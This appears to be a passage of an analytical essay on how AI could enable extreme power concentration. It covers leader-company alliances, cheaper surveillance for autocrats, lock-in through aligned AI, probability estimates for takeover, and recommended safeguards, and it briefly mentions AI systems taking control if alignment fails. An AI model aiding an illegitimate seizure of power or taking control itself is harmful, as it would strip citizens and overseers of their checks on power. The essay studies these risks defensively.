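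The story shows why such an alliance might not last. At first the head of government has the soldiers and the company has the AI. As AI replaces soldiers, whoever controls the AI's training gains the force that the head of government used to command. A head of government who foresaw this would try to take over the company first. The public quarrels of 2026 between Anthropic and the US government also suggest that companies and governments will not always want to cooperate. In a democracy, the head of government would also have to get past the courts, the legislature and the next election. Hadshar notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies.

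An autocrat has already removed many of these obstacles, and AI could help him control the population with far fewer people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 people, and more than 170,000 informants. Software can read messages and recognise faces, so he would have fewer staff to pay and less risk of their sympathising with the people they watch.

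Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez studied six AI systems for mass surveillance, predictive policing and manipulating information (described in Bernard, 2026, *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*). They found that AI can widen the reach of authoritarian practices, lower their cost and make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Some of the systems were in democracies, so an elected leader could inherit tools of repression. The study is good evidence that AI makes repression cheaper, but six selected systems cannot show how much longer it makes a regime last.

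To control the future of the world, an autocracy would have to keep control at home, overtake the democracies in AI, and then defeat, buy off or outgrow them. It would also have to keep its armed forces loyal during the change, because officers who realised that machines were about to make them unnecessary would have a reason to act against it while they still could.

### Whether control could last for centuries

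The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that stable totalitarianism is possible, and that succession is the main obstacle. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008) and a summary on Econlib (2005), he argues that totalitarian states have often softened after a founder died and less committed people took over. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping began to open China's economy two years after Mao died. In his view, a regime could keep future leaders committed by isolating them from the outside world, but it would then fall dangerously far behind its rivals.

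A world government would escape the dilemma, because it would have no rivals to fall behind. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. These are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much his argument depends on whether outside rivals exist.

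North Korea is a partial counterexample. Its ruling family has handed over power twice while South Korea became much richer and freer. Isolation has kept the North poor, as Caplan would expect, and it has relied on Chinese support. But the regime's survival suggests that a government willing to fall behind can last a long time if nobody invades.

AI could solve the problem of succession without an heir. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever human minds can, would make extremely stable institutions feasible. They identify ageing, rebellion, foreign intervention and social change as past sources of instability, and explain how AI might deal with each. The argument has three steps:

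1. An institution could store a detailed record of its goals digitally and correct any errors by comparing copies.
2. AI systems aligned with those goals could interpret and carry them out indefinitely, since software does not age and can be restored from an earlier version.
3. If the institution controlled most of the world's economic and military power, no human opponent could overthrow it.

The first step is the easiest to defend. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a record, and each has a 1% chance of developing a particular error before the next check. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two copies are wrong is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.001%. Institutions could keep many more copies and store them far apart.

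However, errors are not independent if every copy has the same flaw from the start, or if one attacker can change them all. Perfect copying also preserves words more easily than their meaning. The US Supreme Court allowed segregated railway carriages in 1896 and prohibited segregated schools in 1954, under the same Fourteenth Amendment promise of "equal protection of the laws". Finnveden and colleagues can reply that an institution could also store an AI that understands the founders' intentions and consult it about new cases. That would require an AI that both understands and obeys those intentions, and Christiano doubts anyone can build one yet.

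Stability also conflicts with learning. Rulers who wanted to prevent any change in values might have to forbid some kinds of philosophy and science, or limit what their AI was allowed to conclude. These restrictions could make them fall behind a rival. Lost learning would be less dangerous to rulers who controlled the whole world, but they might hesitate to commit forever to goals they could later regret.

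Finnveden and colleagues claim mainly that lock-in is feasible, not that anyone should build such an institution, and their third step assumes a concentration of power that does not exist today. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of the blog's own case that this century could shape the distant future, and describes the blog's main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Still, control would not have to last a million years to matter. A regime with a 0.5% yearly risk of collapse would probably last for more than a lifetime.

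### How likely it is

In November 2026, the research organisation Forethought published *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) in its newsletter. It estimates a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem, so it takes obedient AI for granted.

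Someone who doubts either assumption should expect a lower figure. For instance, if superintelligence has a 70% chance of arriving this century, and alignment then has a 50% chance of being solved, both assumptions hold with a probability of 35%, and these routes contribute about 8 percentage points to the overall risk. The 23% does not include the risk that alignment fails and AI systems take control instead.

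nonplus reached the figure by combining gut estimates with a simple model that uses more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. Models of this kind can be very sensitive to small changes in their inputs. If a route to control has four steps and each has a 70% chance of succeeding, the whole route has a 24% chance. At 60% per step the chance is 13%, and at 80% it is 41%. Few people could say with confidence which of these estimates is right for a kind of event that has never happened.

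A highly simplified calculation in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a much lower figure, putting the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. The two figures are for different outcomes, since a tiny group could control the main decisions about the future without trying to control everyone's private life. But that probably does not explain the whole gap, and neither figure deserves much weight on its own.

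The comparison between routes is more informative than the total. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the 23% total. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who allies with a leading AI company.

nonplus explains the lower figure for companies by pointing out that a company has to get past its own government, which can see the danger and has the means to stop it. A head of government already commands soldiers and police, can demand information from companies and can often present a seizure of power as a lawful response to an emergency. He still needs AI good enough to replace the people who might refuse to help him, but he can order it, buy it or take it. A company that has the AI cannot acquire an army so easily.

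The government's advantage would be much smaller if officials noticed too late or already depended on the company's AI for their own security. It would also be a poor safeguard if the officials meant to stop the company sided with it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend setting rules on the legitimate use of AI, enforcing them with technical measures, and dividing power among enough groups to prevent a coup. A legislature, a court and a rival developer with good AI of their own could each make it harder for a president and a company to act together.
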